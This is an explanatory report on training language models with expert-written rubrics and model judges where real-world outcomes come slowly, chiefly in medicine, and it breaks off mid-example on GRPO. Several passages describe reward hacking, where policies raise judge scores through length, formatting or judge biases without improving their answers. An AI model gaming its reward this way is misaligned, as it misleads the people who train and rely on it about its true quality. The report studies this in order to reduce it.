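# Expert rubrics and model judges as training rewards where real outcomes come slowly

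## Why some work cannot be trained on its real results

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. Each attempt receives a number, called the reward, and training makes whatever earned a high reward more frequent. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, use reinforcement learning late in training, after the model has learned to predict text from an enormous body of writing. Researchers call the model being trained the policy.

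Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check an answer at once, as in mathematics and programming. Much other work has no such check. The real result of medical advice or a research plan is known only months or years later, if ever. Developers who want to train on such work use a stand-in, usually a rubric and a judge. The rubric is a list of weighted criteria for one task, and the judge is a second model that uses it to score each answer. It is still unclear whether a model trained this way gets better at the work or only at producing answers that judges score highly.

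### From reward to better answers

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability and draws one, so the same question can get different answers. Training uses this variation. The developer gives the policy (the model being trained) one question many times, scores each answer, and adjusts the policy's internal numbers to make the choices in the higher-scoring answers more probable. The adjusted policy then gets the next question.

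Suppose a policy attempts 17 × 24 sixteen times and gets the correct answer, 408, four times. Each correct answer earns 1 and each wrong one 0, so the average is 0.25. A correct answer is 0.75 above the average and a wrong one 0.25 below, and these differences set the direction and size of the adjustment. The methods that tended to produce 408 become more common, though nobody has shown the policy a correct method. If all sixteen attempts had scored the same, the policy would have learned nothing from this kind of comparison.

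Sixteen is a realistic number, since Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) sampled that many answers to each medical or scientific prompt in *Rubrics as Rewards*. But a single number for an answer of several hundred words gives little information, because it does not show which sentence earned the reward. Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) discuss this problem as credit assignment in *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation*. Developers compensate by scoring many answers. When Rezaei and colleagues trained small models in the standard way, with a judge, each run made five passes over 12,519 medical prompts and sampled sixteen answers per prompt each time, for a total of about a million scored answers per model.

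### Why exact checks suited mathematics and code

A verifiable reward comes from an exact check, such as comparing an answer with a known one or running a suite of tests. The check takes little compute and gives its result immediately, so it can be run a million times during training. It is also hard to exploit, because a wrong sum earns 0 however well the answer is written.

For open-ended tasks, developers already used a method in which people choose between pairs of answers and a reward model learns to predict their choices. Gunjal and colleagues note that such reward models tend to favor superficial features like length and formatting. A policy can then get a higher reward by writing longer answers. This is reward hacking, which means raising the reward without improving what it is meant to measure. In *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, Wolfe attributes the success of exact checks largely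 to their resistance to reward hacking. A fixed rule is harder to exploit, so developers can train for longer and on more data before problems appear. He credits rewards based on such checks with much of the recent progress in models that reason at length, and describes the gains on tasks without them as less uniform.

Mathematics and code also have the advantage that checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. A model can therefore generate problems in bulk and keep the ones that check out as training material, as Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei proposes that the ease of training a model to do a task is "proportional" to how easy the task is to verify, though this is a rule of thumb drawn from the history of the field, not a measurement. He adds that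 some tasks become easier to check with advance preparation. If the task is to name a Dutch footballer, for example, a list of famous ones helps, though an unlisted name still takes work to confirm. Writing a rubric is a similar kind of preparation.

Even an exact check can miss qualities that matter. A program can pass every test and still be miserable to maintain five years later. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay quoted at length in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, that models excel at self-contained coding problems, but that their effect on real software engineering is harder to measure and was, in their view at the time, modest. Code is therefore only partly verifiable, because tests quickly check some of what matters and the rest becomes clear only over time.

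### Advice, research and writing

Take a woman of sixty with moderately raised blood pressure who asks whether to start a drug. The outcome is whether she has a stroke or a heart attack, or suffers harm from the drug, and that can take many years to show. (Not all medical advice is so slow. If she had asked about a sudden pain in her chest, a hospital could often say within a day whether she was right to come in.)

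When her result comes, it is weak evidence of whether the advice was good. Suppose good advice cuts her risk of a stroke over five years from 5% to 4%. Then 95 in 100 women like her would have no stroke even after the worse advice, and four in 100 would have one even after the better advice. A clinical trial run to the usual standards, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching a real difference, would need about 6,700 patients in each group to tell the two apart. The training loop also needs a reward for each of sixteen different answers to this one patient, who can follow only one of them. By the time her five years are up, the developer will have replaced the policy that advised her many times.

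Training on old medical records avoids the delay because their outcomes are already known, but each record shows only the result of the treatment the doctor chose, which may differ from what the policy would advise. Doctors also treat sicker patients more aggressively, so the stronger treatment can look more dangerous. Randomised trials remove that distortion, but they are slow. Dasey, in *AI Acceleration Has Natural Speed Bumps*, contrasts them with mathematical proofs, which software can check instantly, while a trial can go only as fast as the disease progresses and patients are recruited. Transformer suggests that trials of medicines meant to slow ageing might take 60 years.

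Research plans raise a different difficulty, because people can disagree about what counts as a plan's outcome. Suppose a policy proposes an experiment on whether a compound slows tumour growth in mice. The plan could be judged a success if it yields a finding that others can replicate, but the experiment might take months, and the replication might come years later or never. The result also depends on more than the quality of the plan. A well-designed test of a false idea should find no effect, a sloppy test of a true idea may still reach the right result, and contaminated cells or a careless technician can make a good plan fail. Laboratories carry out only a few of the plans they consider, so most plans will never have a result.

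The events that would test a piece of professional writing are often rare. A clause that limits a client's liability is tested only in a dispute, and most contracts never reach one. Years without a dispute don't show whether the clause is good. If a dispute does come, the result also depends on the facts, the opposing lawyers and the court. Other writing gets a quicker response. A sales letter brings in any orders within days, and a grant application gets a decision within months. But that decision is a panel's opinion of the proposal, made before anyone knows how the research will turn out.

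### Answer, score, opinion, outcome

When developers can't train on the real outcome, they train on a judge's score instead. The policy writes an answer, and the judge scores it. In rubric training, the score combines the weights of the criteria the answer meets. Developers want the score to match an expert's opinion of the answer, because experts usually have some idea of what leads to a good outcome.

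In arithmetic, the score, the correctness of the answer, expert judgment and the real outcome nearly coincide. If the correct answer is 408, a response scores 1 exactly when it gives 408, any expert would agree with that score, and the outcome depends only on being right. Gunjal and colleagues make this point formally by treating an exact check as a rubric with a single criterion. In other work the four differ, and the difference can arise at any step between the score and the outcome.

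A judge model may mark a criterion as met when it is not. Wolfe lists several known biases of judge models, including a tendency to score longer answers higher and a weakness on questions the judge could not answer itself. Training amplifies these faults, because any answer that benefits from one becomes more probable. Rezaei and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which policies earned high scores from the judge used to train them, but a panel of other strong judges did not prefer their answers.

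A judge may apply every criterion in a rubric correctly and still arrive at a score no expert would give. For example, a rubric for the blood-pressure question might require a suitable class of drug, the common side effects and a follow-up visit. An answer could meet all three requirements and also tell the patient to stop another medicine overnight. If no criterion covers that advice, the answer still gets a perfect score, though a physician would reject it immediately.

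Even when no model is at fault, a physician and most of her colleagues can approve advice that is wrong because the profession is mistaken. A judge model that predicts their opinions more accurately doesn't help, because it only reproduces the mistake more faithfully.

A model judge's scores can predict outcomes less well than the expert opinion they approximate. Suppose scores correlate with expert opinion at 0.8, and expert opinion correlates with outcomes at 0.6. If scores are related to outcomes only through expert opinion, and the relationships are linear, the correlations multiply, so scores correlate with outcomes at 0.48. The first assumption can fail, because a judge with access to more evidence than the expert might predict outcomes better than the expert does. A developer who tested that judge only for agreement with experts would count its best judgements as errors.

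### The dispute over slow feedback

Narayanan and Kapoor hold that slow feedback from the world limits how fast AI can improve at consequential work. They compare AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess in a few hours of play against itself, with self-driving cars. Both improve by repeatedly trying, collecting data and trying again, but the cars took more than two decades because safety limited how far developers could scale up each round. In a slide for the World Bank, Narayanan says more generally that learning from the internet is over and AI now needs to learn by doing. Where AI has to go beyond what people already know, he and Kapoor expect it to need experiments on people and organisations, which societies will rightly limit. They add that much of what an organisation knows is not written down. The same problem affects rubrics, which can convey only what their authors know when writing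 them, and model judges, which cannot supply the result of a trial that nobody has run. As an example of failure, Narayanan and Kapoor cite a tool made by the health-software company Epic to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It appeared accurate in internal validation, then missed two thirds of cases in hospitals and overwhelmed physicians with false alarms. This is good evidence that a laboratory score can mislead, but weaker evidence that slow feedback limits progress, since sepsis shows itself quickly. In their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they go further and predict slow effects on society even if capabilities keep advancing fast, because many of the limits lie outside AI systems.

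The opposing case is that much important work fails for lack of knowledge that somebody already has. A patient with high blood pressure needs what a good physician would tell her, and physicians can write that down as criteria for a model judge to apply in seconds. Large tasks also contain many smaller ones that a computer can check exactly, and skills learned on checkable work may carry over to the rest. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, takes roughly this last position, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*. He puts a 90% chance on what he calls a country of geniuses in a data centre within ten years, and names the difficulty of verification as one of his remaining doubts. Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, argues in Transformer that a model able to pick up many digital skills quickly has probably learned how to learn efficiently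 in general, so a small sample of real-world results might be enough to confirm that this ability carries over to other work. A teenager, for example, learns to drive in about twenty hours. On this view, most training can use good substitutes for real outcomes, with occasional checks against real results.

The two sides are closer on some points than this suggests. Amodei accepts that even a very capable AI would have to wait for experiments that can only run one after another. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a discussion with Ajeya Cotra, who studies the risks of advanced AI, Narayanan said that substantial transfer from games to open-ended tasks and truly convincing simulations would count against his view. Cotra replied that such transfer is hard to measure from outside because testers need to know what a model was trained on, and the companies do not release that information.

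## How experts and models write rubrics

Much of the work on expert rubrics starts from HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 test of how chatbots handle medical conversations. For its 5,000 conversations, 262 physicians who between them have practised in 60 countries wrote 48,562 criteria, or about ten per conversation. OpenAI built HealthBench to test models, but other developers have since trained models on its criteria as well.

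### From a conversation to a score

According to *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests that includes HealthBench, a language model generated most of HealthBench's conversations from lists that physicians wrote. OpenAI filtered the results for relevance, realism and consistency, and physicians then wrote separate criteria for each conversation. Another 34 criteria, which several physicians approved, recur across 3,671 of the conversations. They cover behaviour that matters in many cases, such as recognising an emergency and sending the patient to hospital.

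Each HealthBench criterion has a weight between −10 and +10, negative for harmful content. In the sample conversation in *HealthBench*, UK Government BEIS's guide to running the test, an answer earns 5 points for explaining why the patient needs insulin. An answer's score is the sum of the weights of the criteria it meets, divided by the sum of the positive weights.

Take a made-up case. A patient writes that for the past week his chest has felt tight when he climbs the stairs. New chest tightness on exertion can mean that a coronary artery has narrowed and that a heart attack may follow, so a physician might write this rubric:

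| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Urges urgent assessment | +10 |
| Names warning signs | +5 |
| Asks about current medicines | +3 |
| Says the pain is harmless | −7 |

(The medicines matter because nitrates, a common treatment for this kind of pain, can cause a dangerous drop in blood pressure in someone who has taken sildenafil.)

The positive weights add up to 18. An answer that tells him to get assessed the same day and lists the warning signs, but does not ask about his medicines, scores 15/18, or 0.83. If that answer also says the pain is harmless, it loses 7 points and scores 8/18, or 0.44. An answer that lists the warning signs and asks about medicines, but never urges him to see anyone, also scores 8/18. So an answer that contradicts itself gets the same score as one that leaves out the most important advice, though a cardiologist might well rate them differently.

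Rubric writers also have to choose how many criteria to include. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how 141 physicians built a Chinese test of 2,500 cases. In a pilot, rubrics with too few criteria missed the core of a case, and rubrics with too many spread the score over minor details. Most cases needed between 28 and 32 criteria, so the team used 30 for every case. A second physician reviewed each case.

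### Rubric writing as paid work

*This doctor is training AI to do her job*, a February 2026 CNN report by Gold, describes how Alice Chiao, a physician who used to teach emergency medicine at Stanford University, trains models. Chiao writes questions from cases she has seen, sometimes as a patient would ask them and sometimes in the jargon of an intake form. She steps in when a model's answer is misleading, alarmist or unsafe. She works through Mercor, a company that recruits experts for AI developers. Its experts consult others in their field, write a rubric and grade answers against it.

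Mercor works with tens of thousands of experts and pays some of them hundreds of dollars an hour. Its chief executive, Brendan Foody, told CNN that it pays out more than $1 million a day. An analyst at PitchBook, a firm that tracks private companies, valued the industry at $17 billion or more. Demand is highest for software engineers, followed by experts in finance, medicine and law.

Foody also described a less successful case. Mercor hired comedians from the *Harvard Lampoon*, a humour magazine, to write rubrics that would make a model funnier, but people disagree about what is funny. Chiao's reservation is that sitting with a patient gives an experienced doctor a "gut feeling" that goes beyond the history and the lab values, and a rubric for a written conversation can't include that feeling.

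### Rubrics that models write

Expert time is expensive, so developers also get criteria from models. The simplest way is to give a model the question and have it write a rubric, but this can make judging worse. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o pick the better answer in each of 350 pairs. Without a rubric, it was right 55.6% of the time. With rubrics that a model had written from the question alone, it was right 42.9% of the time, worse than chance. When the model writing the rubrics could also see sample answers, GPT-4o was right 66.8% of the time.

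Sample answers help because they show where answers differ. Shen and colleagues went further and split up any criterion that more than two of eight sample answers met, since a criterion that most answers meet does little to separate them. They also removed duplicates, gave less weight to correlated criteria, and dropped any criterion that favoured a weaker model's answers over a stronger model's. Accuracy rose to 73.3%. The last filter assumes that the stronger model's answer is better, which will sometimes be false.

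*RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses models instead of experts to write rubrics for about 110,000 questions in medicine, science, writing and other fields. Several models, each given a reference answer, write criteria separately, because any one model has blind spots. They follow a set of rules, including that each criterion should cover a single point. A model then merges the lists, cutting repeats and resolving conflicts. Finally, a model compares two answers that already score well and adds criteria for whatever makes an answer exceptional. For example, "Is the code correct?" might become a check that the code handles an edge case efficiently. The rules allow at most 25 criteria, but the medical and writing rubrics average more than 30.

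Li and colleagues trained the same small model on rubrics from each stage and scored it on HealthBench. The model scored 22.8 before this training and 60.9 with rubrics that one model wrote without the rules or a reference answer. Adding the rules and a reference answer raised the score to 63.8, pooling several models raised it to 65.0, and the harder criteria raised it to 66.2. Most of the gain came from the plainest rubrics. Physicians wrote HealthBench's criteria, so the extra steps did bring the model closer to what physicians reward. Li and colleagues trained only on criteria that add points because judges apply penalties less accurately, which would remove the −7 from the chest-tightness rubric.

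Other methods reuse criteria that physicians have already written. *Health-SCORE* (Yang, Janghorbani et al., 2026) grouped HealthBench criteria that test for the same kind of fault, such as inventing information, whether a patient's details or a laboratory result, and condensed the groups into 29 general criteria. For each new question, a model selects the ones that apply. This takes much less work than writing new criteria for every question, but a list of 29 is unlikely to include the warning signs for chest tightness. *RubricRAG* (2026) keeps more of the detail by having a model look up physicians' criteria for similar questions before it writes new ones. All these methods produce the rubric before training begins, though developers can also revise it as the policy changes.

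### How far physicians agree

Physicians often disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 marks of "met" or "not met" that 186 of the physicians gave on the 34 shared criteria. Almost every answer had exactly two graders per criterion, and they disagreed 22.5% of the time. Because 77% of all marks were "met", two physicians marking at random at that rate would disagree only about 35% of the time.

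Borgohain and Mariathas then used a statistical model to divide the variation in the marks by source. Some physicians are consistently stricter than others, but this accounts for only 2.4% of the variation. Differences between criteria, some of which are harder to meet, account for 15.8%. Neither the physician nor the criterion explains the remaining 81.8%.

The unexplained 81.8% includes differences in quality between answers as well as disagreement between physicians, because the statistical model has no term for the answer under review. Suppose two physicians grade 100 answers against one criterion, agree every time and pass 77 of them. The marks vary only because some answers are better than others, yet the model would count all of that variation as unexplained. Borgohain and Mariathas mostly treat the 81.8% as noise in physicians' judgement, which overstates the noise.

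Their other figures allow a rough correction. When marks are 0 or 1, the variance between two physicians grading the same answer is half their disagreement rate, or about 0.11, and the total variance is 0.18. So about 60% of the variation comes from physicians disagreeing over the same answer, and a little over 20 of the 81.8 percentage points come from real differences between answers. Physicians still disagree a lot, and little of that disagreement comes from a few harsh or lenient graders whom a developer could identify and remove.

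Some of the disagreement between physicians comes from missing information. Physicians split on 28.0% of marks where the conversation left out relevant context or was ambiguously worded, against 13.4% where the medicine was uncertain and 13.2% where neither was true. In the chest-tightness case, the patient does not say whether the pain also comes at rest. If an answer tells him to see his doctor this week, one physician may accept that as urgent and another may not. Adding the missing facts to the question should help, but these categories explain only about 3% of the differences in how often physicians split. No physician graded the same answer twice, so it is unknown how many splits are settled differences of opinion and how many would change if the same physician regraded the answer on another day.

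The study also measured only whether answers met the criteria, not whether the criteria were the right ones. *ClinConsensus*, by Zheng and colleagues, offers some evidence on this. Physicians answered 285 of its cases, and other physicians graded the answers, which met an average of 10.2 of the 30 criteria, or 34%. The score may be low partly because physicians write briefly and leave out things they would say in person. The team had also dropped cases on which models scored above 50%, which left the harder rubrics. Even so, a model that met all 30 criteria would write answers quite unlike those of most physicians.

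### Criteria that bundle several demands

A single criterion often covers several things at once. *Are We Grading Properly?* (Dixit and Hosseini, 2026) studied this fault in three medical tests, mainly HealthBench Professional, which OpenAI made by selecting 525 cases from 15,079 real conversations with clinicians (*MDIA*, 2026). Five judge models checked its 1,135 criteria and, depending on the judge, rated between 11.4% and 29.6% of them as bundled in this way. In 89.1% of conversations, a majority of the judges also found that the rubric lacked a criterion the question called for. These rates are uncertain because the judges often disagreed about which criteria were faulty.

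The experiment on bundles is stronger evidence because Dixit and Hosseini changed only the rubric and had the same judge regrade the same answers. They split each bundle into separate criteria and divided its points equally among them. Suppose the criterion on warning signs gives 5 points for naming "at least one of" five signs. An answer that names one sign gets 5 points before the split and 1 point after it. If the criterion instead requires "all of" the five, an answer that names four gets nothing before the split and 4 points after it. For penalties, the split has the opposite effect on the score. If the −7 applies to an answer that does at least one of two harmful things, an answer that does one loses 7 points before the split and 3.5 after it.

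The scores moved as expected from this arithmetic. In the HealthBench Professional conversations with such bundles, splitting the "at least one of" criteria lowered scores by 8 to 16 points out of 100, and splitting the "all of" criteria raised them by 19. Averaged over the whole test, the changes were much smaller, and their direction depended on how many of the bundles were penalties.

| Test | Share of "at least one of" bundles that are penalties | Change in average score after splitting |
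|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Professional | 11% | Down 0.6 to 2.9 points |
| LiveMedBench | 45% | Down 0.2 to 0.6 from "at least one of", up by about 0.6 or less from "all of" |
| MentalHealthBench | 53% | Up by 0.2 to 1.8 in seven of eight comparisons, flat in the other |

The rise on MentalHealthBench is the least certain of these, since only three of the eight comparisons clearly differ from zero. The order of the models stayed the same on both HealthBench Professional and MentalHealthBench, so the problem matters little for choosing the best model. It matters more for training, which compares answers to the same question from the same policy. An "at least one of" criterion gives the same reward for one warning sign as for five, so it doesn't reward the policy for naming the other four.

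Dixit and Hosseini acknowledge that splitting a criterion is not always right. A physician may have meant that any one warning sign is enough, in which case the original criterion was correct. Deciding between the two versions requires a clinician's judgement, which the study did not collect.

### Linking criteria to medical evidence

In medicine, a physician's opinion ranks below a good trial as evidence. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) object in *GAPS* that HealthBench has no formal link to this ranking. Its physicians chose the criteria and weights without stating why one criterion should count for more than another. A reader of the chest-tightness rubric can't tell whether the +10 comes from a guideline, a trial or one physician's habit.

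Chen and colleagues tried to build that link for lung cancer. They started from an American treatment guideline and traced its citations back three steps to get a fixed collection of sources. For each question, an AI agent works out which patients, treatments, comparisons and outcomes are relevant. It then searches for evidence in the order that guideline writers use, starting with guidelines, followed by reviews that combine trials, single randomised trials and observational studies. If it finds too little, it widens the search, for example to a broader group of patients. It then summarises the evidence, notes how certain it is, and turns the summary into criteria with sources. The criteria have three levels of useful content, from essential to optional, and four levels of error. An error at the most serious level sets the whole score to zero. If telling the patient that his chest pain is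 harmless counted as such an error, an answer that met every other criterion would score 0 instead of the 11/18 it gets from the rubric above.

The published set has 92 questions and 1,691 criteria. Its automatic scoring matched the consensus of five senior clinicians 90% of the time, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.77. This is good evidence that the judges apply the criteria as clinicians would, but it does not test whether the criteria follow from the clinical evidence. Chen and colleagues say that people still need to check the criteria, and the sources make this easier because a clinician can look up the trial behind a criterion. A criterion's weight depends on its level, not on the strength of its evidence, so an essential point backed by weak evidence counts as much as one backed by large trials.

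## How a judge model scores an answer

In a typical scoring call, the developer's software sends the judge the patient's conversation, the policy's answer and one criterion from the rubric. The judge returns a verdict of met or not met, and the software combines the verdicts on all the criteria into the reward.

### One verdict at a time

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of setting up the judge call. In the standard version, the judge writes a short explanation and then "true" or "false". An answer must meet every requirement in a criterion, but examples after words such as "including" are optional. An answer that names only sweating would therefore meet "names warning signs, including pain at rest and breathlessness" but fail "names pain at rest and breathlessness".

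Penalties need a separate rule. The judge has to decide whether the criterion describes the answer, not whether the answer is good. If a criterion penalizes telling the man with chest tightness that his pain is harmless, the correct verdict for a good answer is "false", because a good answer doesn't say this. A judge that rated the answer's quality instead would return "true" and penalize the good answer.

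If the judge checks each criterion in a separate call, scoring sixteen answers to one question against ten criteria takes 160 calls. A developer can cut this to sixteen by putting the whole rubric into each call, but Zhang and colleagues found that this lowered the judge's accuracy in seven of eight settings. The smaller of their two judges also marked more criteria as met, especially those early in the list. The policy learns nothing from a question when all its answers earn the same reward. In the worst setting, the share of questions on which all eight answers did so rose from 2.6% to 33.8%.

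### From verdicts to a score

One common formula gives credit for wanted criteria that the answer meets and for unwanted ones that it avoids:

score = (weights of wanted criteria met + weights of unwanted criteria avoided) ÷ (sum of all weights)

*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) scores science answers with a formula that ignores minus signs. In the chest-tightness rubric, the −7 for false reassurance would count as 7 points that an answer earns by not giving any, so the weights add up to 10 + 5 + 3 + 7 = 25. HealthBench's formula divides by 18, the sum of the positive weights alone.

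| Answer | Credit for avoiding harm | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Urges urgent assessment and names warning signs | 22/25 = 0.88 | 15/18 = 0.83 |
| The same answer, wrongly credited with asking about medicines | 25/25 = 1.00 | 18/18 = 1.00 |
| The first answer, plus "the pain is harmless" | 15/25 = 0.60 | 8/18 = 0.44 |
| A refusal to help | 7/25 = 0.28 | 0/18 = 0 |

One wrong verdict gives the first answer a perfect score under either formula. The reward then doesn't train the policy to start asking about medicines, because an answer that asks can't score any higher.

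For a single question, the two formulas always rank answers in the same order, because the first score equals (18 × the HealthBench score + 7) / 25. The gaps between answers are smaller under the first formula, but many training methods divide each answer's distance from the average by the spread of the scores. With those methods, both formulas give the policy the same training signal. The choice of formula still matters when a study reports an average over many questions. A refusal earns 0.28 under the first formula and 0 under HealthBench's, so a 0.6 in one study may not be comparable to a 0.6 in another.

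A weighted sum can give very different answers the same score. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces the fixed weights with a method from exam design. The method estimates how hard each criterion is to meet and how sharply it separates good answers from weak ones, then infers the answer quality that best fits the whole pattern of verdicts. A policy trained this way scored 1.7 points higher across four tests than one trained in the standard way. The method assumes that all the criteria reflect one underlying quality, and the physician who chose the +10 no longer sets the weights.

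### A single overall mark

A developer can also have the judge combine the criteria itself. The judge reads the question, the answer and the whole rubric, and gives one mark, for example from 1 to 10, which the software rescales. This takes one call per answer. The judge can also penalize an answer that contradicts itself about the chest pain more heavily than the arithmetic would. But the single mark doesn't show how much each criterion counted.

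There is good evidence that judges weigh the qualities of an answer differently. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had 21 models pick the better answer in 50,013 pairs and also compare the answers on 87 attributes, such as clarity and level of detail. When two judges picked different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. The paper then estimated from each judge's choices how much weight it gave each attribute. The estimates were stable for any one judge but varied between judges. One of Google's Gemma models, for example, gave more weight to empathy than to correctness. Keeping the attribute comparisons but learning new weights from reference labels raised agreement with those labels from 66.5% to 72.0%.

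This supports setting fixed weights outside the judge when the developer knows what they should be. Although agreement averaged 85.9%, judges that disagreed on the winner agreed on factual accuracy only 64.2% of the time, compared with 91.5% for harmfulness, and changing the weights cannot correct a wrong judgment about the facts.

Overall marks still carry useful information. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, a policy wrote several answers to each question, and a judge used the rubric to mark each answer out of 100 and picked the highest. A stronger judge then scored the chosen answer. On average, it scored 7.8 points higher than a single answer when chosen from four, and 17.2 points higher when chosen from forty. Both judges used the same rubric, so the chosen answers met the rubric better, but their advice may or may not have been better.

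### Prompted and learned judges

The judges described so far are general-purpose models prompted with a rubric. A learned judge is trained on examples to output a score. The older kind of learned judge is a reward model trained on people's choices between answers, so its standard reflects those people's preferences. A developer can change a prompted judge's standard by editing the rubric, but a judge trained on preferences needs new examples.

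Xie and colleagues built a learned judge that still scores one criterion at a time. They used a small model and left its 1.7 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) unchanged. After the model processes the question, the answer and the criterion, a simple classifier converts the model's internal state into a probability that the criterion is met. They trained the classifier on labels from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model.

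The measure of agreement with GPT-4o was macro-F1, which weights "met" and "not met" equally, however rare either is, and equals 1 when every verdict matches. The small model's written verdicts scored 0.443. The classifier scored 0.835 using the same model, so the model's internal state held much more information about the answer than its verdicts did. The learned judge also took less than a tenth of the computing time of a prompted judge with 8 billion parameters.

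However, a trained judge reproduces the mistakes in its training labels and may perform worse in fields it wasn't trained on. The classifier scored 0.718 on medical rubrics when trained on science labels, compared with 0.782 when trained on medical labels.

### False credit and missed credit

Sensitivity is the share of good answers that a judge passes, and specificity is the share of bad answers that it fails. The same terms apply to a single criterion. For "asks about current medicines", sensitivity is the share of answers meeting the criterion that get credit for it, and specificity is the share of answers not meeting it that get no credit.

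Suppose 10 of 100 answers ask about medicines, and a judge checking for this has 90% sensitivity and specificity. It passes 9 of the 10 that ask and 9 of the 90 that don't, so half of its passes are wrong. Its accuracy is 90%. A judge that failed all 100 answers would also be 90% accurate, but the policy would learn nothing from it.

For a penalty, the bad answers are the ones that do the harm, so a judge with low specificity tends to overlook that harm. If the judge misses the false reassurance in the third row of the table, that answer scores 0.88 instead of 0.60.

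### How closely judges match clinicians

OpenAI compared its model GPT-4.1, the judge in HealthBench, with the physicians who had marked answers on the 34 shared criteria. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026), an audit of Google's AI-written health answers, repeated the comparison on 3,000 of the physicians' marks. GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians at a macro-F1 of 0.707, slightly more than the physicians agreed with one another, at 0.681.

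Physicians disagree with each other 22.5% of the time, so matching one physician as well as another does is a low bar. If each physician departed from a shared view at random 13% of the time, two of them would disagree in about 23% of cases, close to the real figure, and a judge that always gave the shared view would reach a macro-F1 of about 0.78. On that simple model, GPT-4.1's score is about a quarter of the way from an ordinary physician's to that judge's. The comparison with physicians also leaves out the criteria written for single conversations, which make up nearly all of HealthBench's 48,562 criteria.

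Judges did much worse in Rwanda. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) used 524 queries of the kind that community health workers ask, each with five answers by models and one by a local clinician. Six Rwandan physicians rated the answers from 1 to 5 on 11 general criteria, such as agreement with medical consensus and possible harm, with two assigned to each answer. The pair discussed any difference of more than one point. The researchers counted a judge as matching the physicians on a criterion if there was a 95% probability that its average score was within 0.2 points of theirs.

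The best of five judges, Claude Opus 4.1, matched the physicians on 4 of the 11 criteria, and the best weighted combination matched them on 5. Gemini 2.5 Pro was usually too lenient and GPT-5 usually too harsh. On demographic bias, nearly every judge gave every answer a perfect score, even answers in which the physicians saw bias. The most expensive judge cost about $0.12 per answer, compared with $9.17 for a physician.

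Training on these scores compares answers to the same question, so a judge's leniency cancels out if it applies equally to every answer, but a preference for longer answers does not. For each additional standard deviation of length, the odds of a higher rating rose by a factor of 1.20 when physicians rated the answers, 2.57 when Claude did and 3.38 when Gemini did, even though the judges were told to ignore length.

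The different rubrics probably explain part of the contrast with HealthBench. It is easier to judge whether an answer tells the patient to go to hospital than to rate, on a five-point scale, how well it fits conditions in Rwanda. Judges also seem to do better when they have a source to check against. In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, the best judge of summaries of clinical notes reached an intraclass correlation of 0.818 with human raters, where 1 is perfect agreement. Williams and colleagues add that some of the disagreement in their own study may be due to physicians' errors, since there was no independent record of the correct answers.

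### Accurate judges that train worse policies

Xie and colleagues tested whether the most accurate judge trains the best policy. They trained the same policy with learned judges of four sizes and with one prompted judge, then had GPT-4o score the resulting policies against the rubrics. The untrained policy scored 0.232.

| Judge | Agreement with GPT-4o (macro-F1) | Score of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|
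| Learned, 0.6 billion parameters | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| Learned, 1.7 billion | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| Learned, 4 billion | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| Learned, 8 billion | 0.864 | 0.506 |
| Prompted, 8 billion | 0.609 | 0.594 |

The most accurate judge trained the worst policy, and the least accurate trained the second best. Xie and colleagues suggest that the larger learned judges gave many answers scores near the maximum, so training had only small score differences to learn from. They tested one family of policies on science questions, so the exact order may not hold elsewhere.

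Zhang and colleagues saw a similar split when they changed only the form of the verdict. Their judges either marked each criterion true or false or rated it from 0 to 10. With ratings, an answer with one warning sign could earn less than an answer with five. Ratings produced fewer ties in all eight settings. With the stronger judge, training on ratings produced the better policy in seven of eight comparisons, although the ratings agreed less well with a panel of three larger models. The gains were small, often about 0.01, and agreement on an eleven-point scale is not quite comparable to agreement on true or false. With the weaker judge, training on ratings produced the better policy in only three of eight comparisons.

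A model that works well as a final grader can be a poor training judge. Zhang and colleagues used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the strong grader for their final tests. *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) used the same model as one of five training judges, each giving an overall mark from the same medical rubrics. With answers limited to 1,024 tokens, the policy trained with gpt-oss-120b scored 0.208 on a sample of HealthBench, below the untrained policy's 0.266. Its answers had grown so long that 97% of them hit the limit. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, all five trained policies beat the untrained one, scoring from 0.296 to 0.339, so the shorter limit probably caused much of the drop.

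The choice of judge does not always matter this much. In *QUBRIC* (2026), three training judges, one far smaller than another, produced policies of similar quality. The researchers attribute this to how reliably each judge applied the rubric and how well it told answers apart, which they consider more important than general ability.

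## How rubric scores train a model, and what gains follow

Most studies of rubric training use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) to update the policy from a judge's scores. GRPO builds on the comparison with the average in the 17 × 24 example.

### One update, step by step

Suppose the policy writes a group of four answers to the man with chest tightness, and the judge scores them with HealthBench's formula. GRPO converts each score into an advantage:

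advantage = (score − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

The standard deviation measures how widely the scores spread around their average. Here the average is 0.46 and the standard deviation is 0.30.

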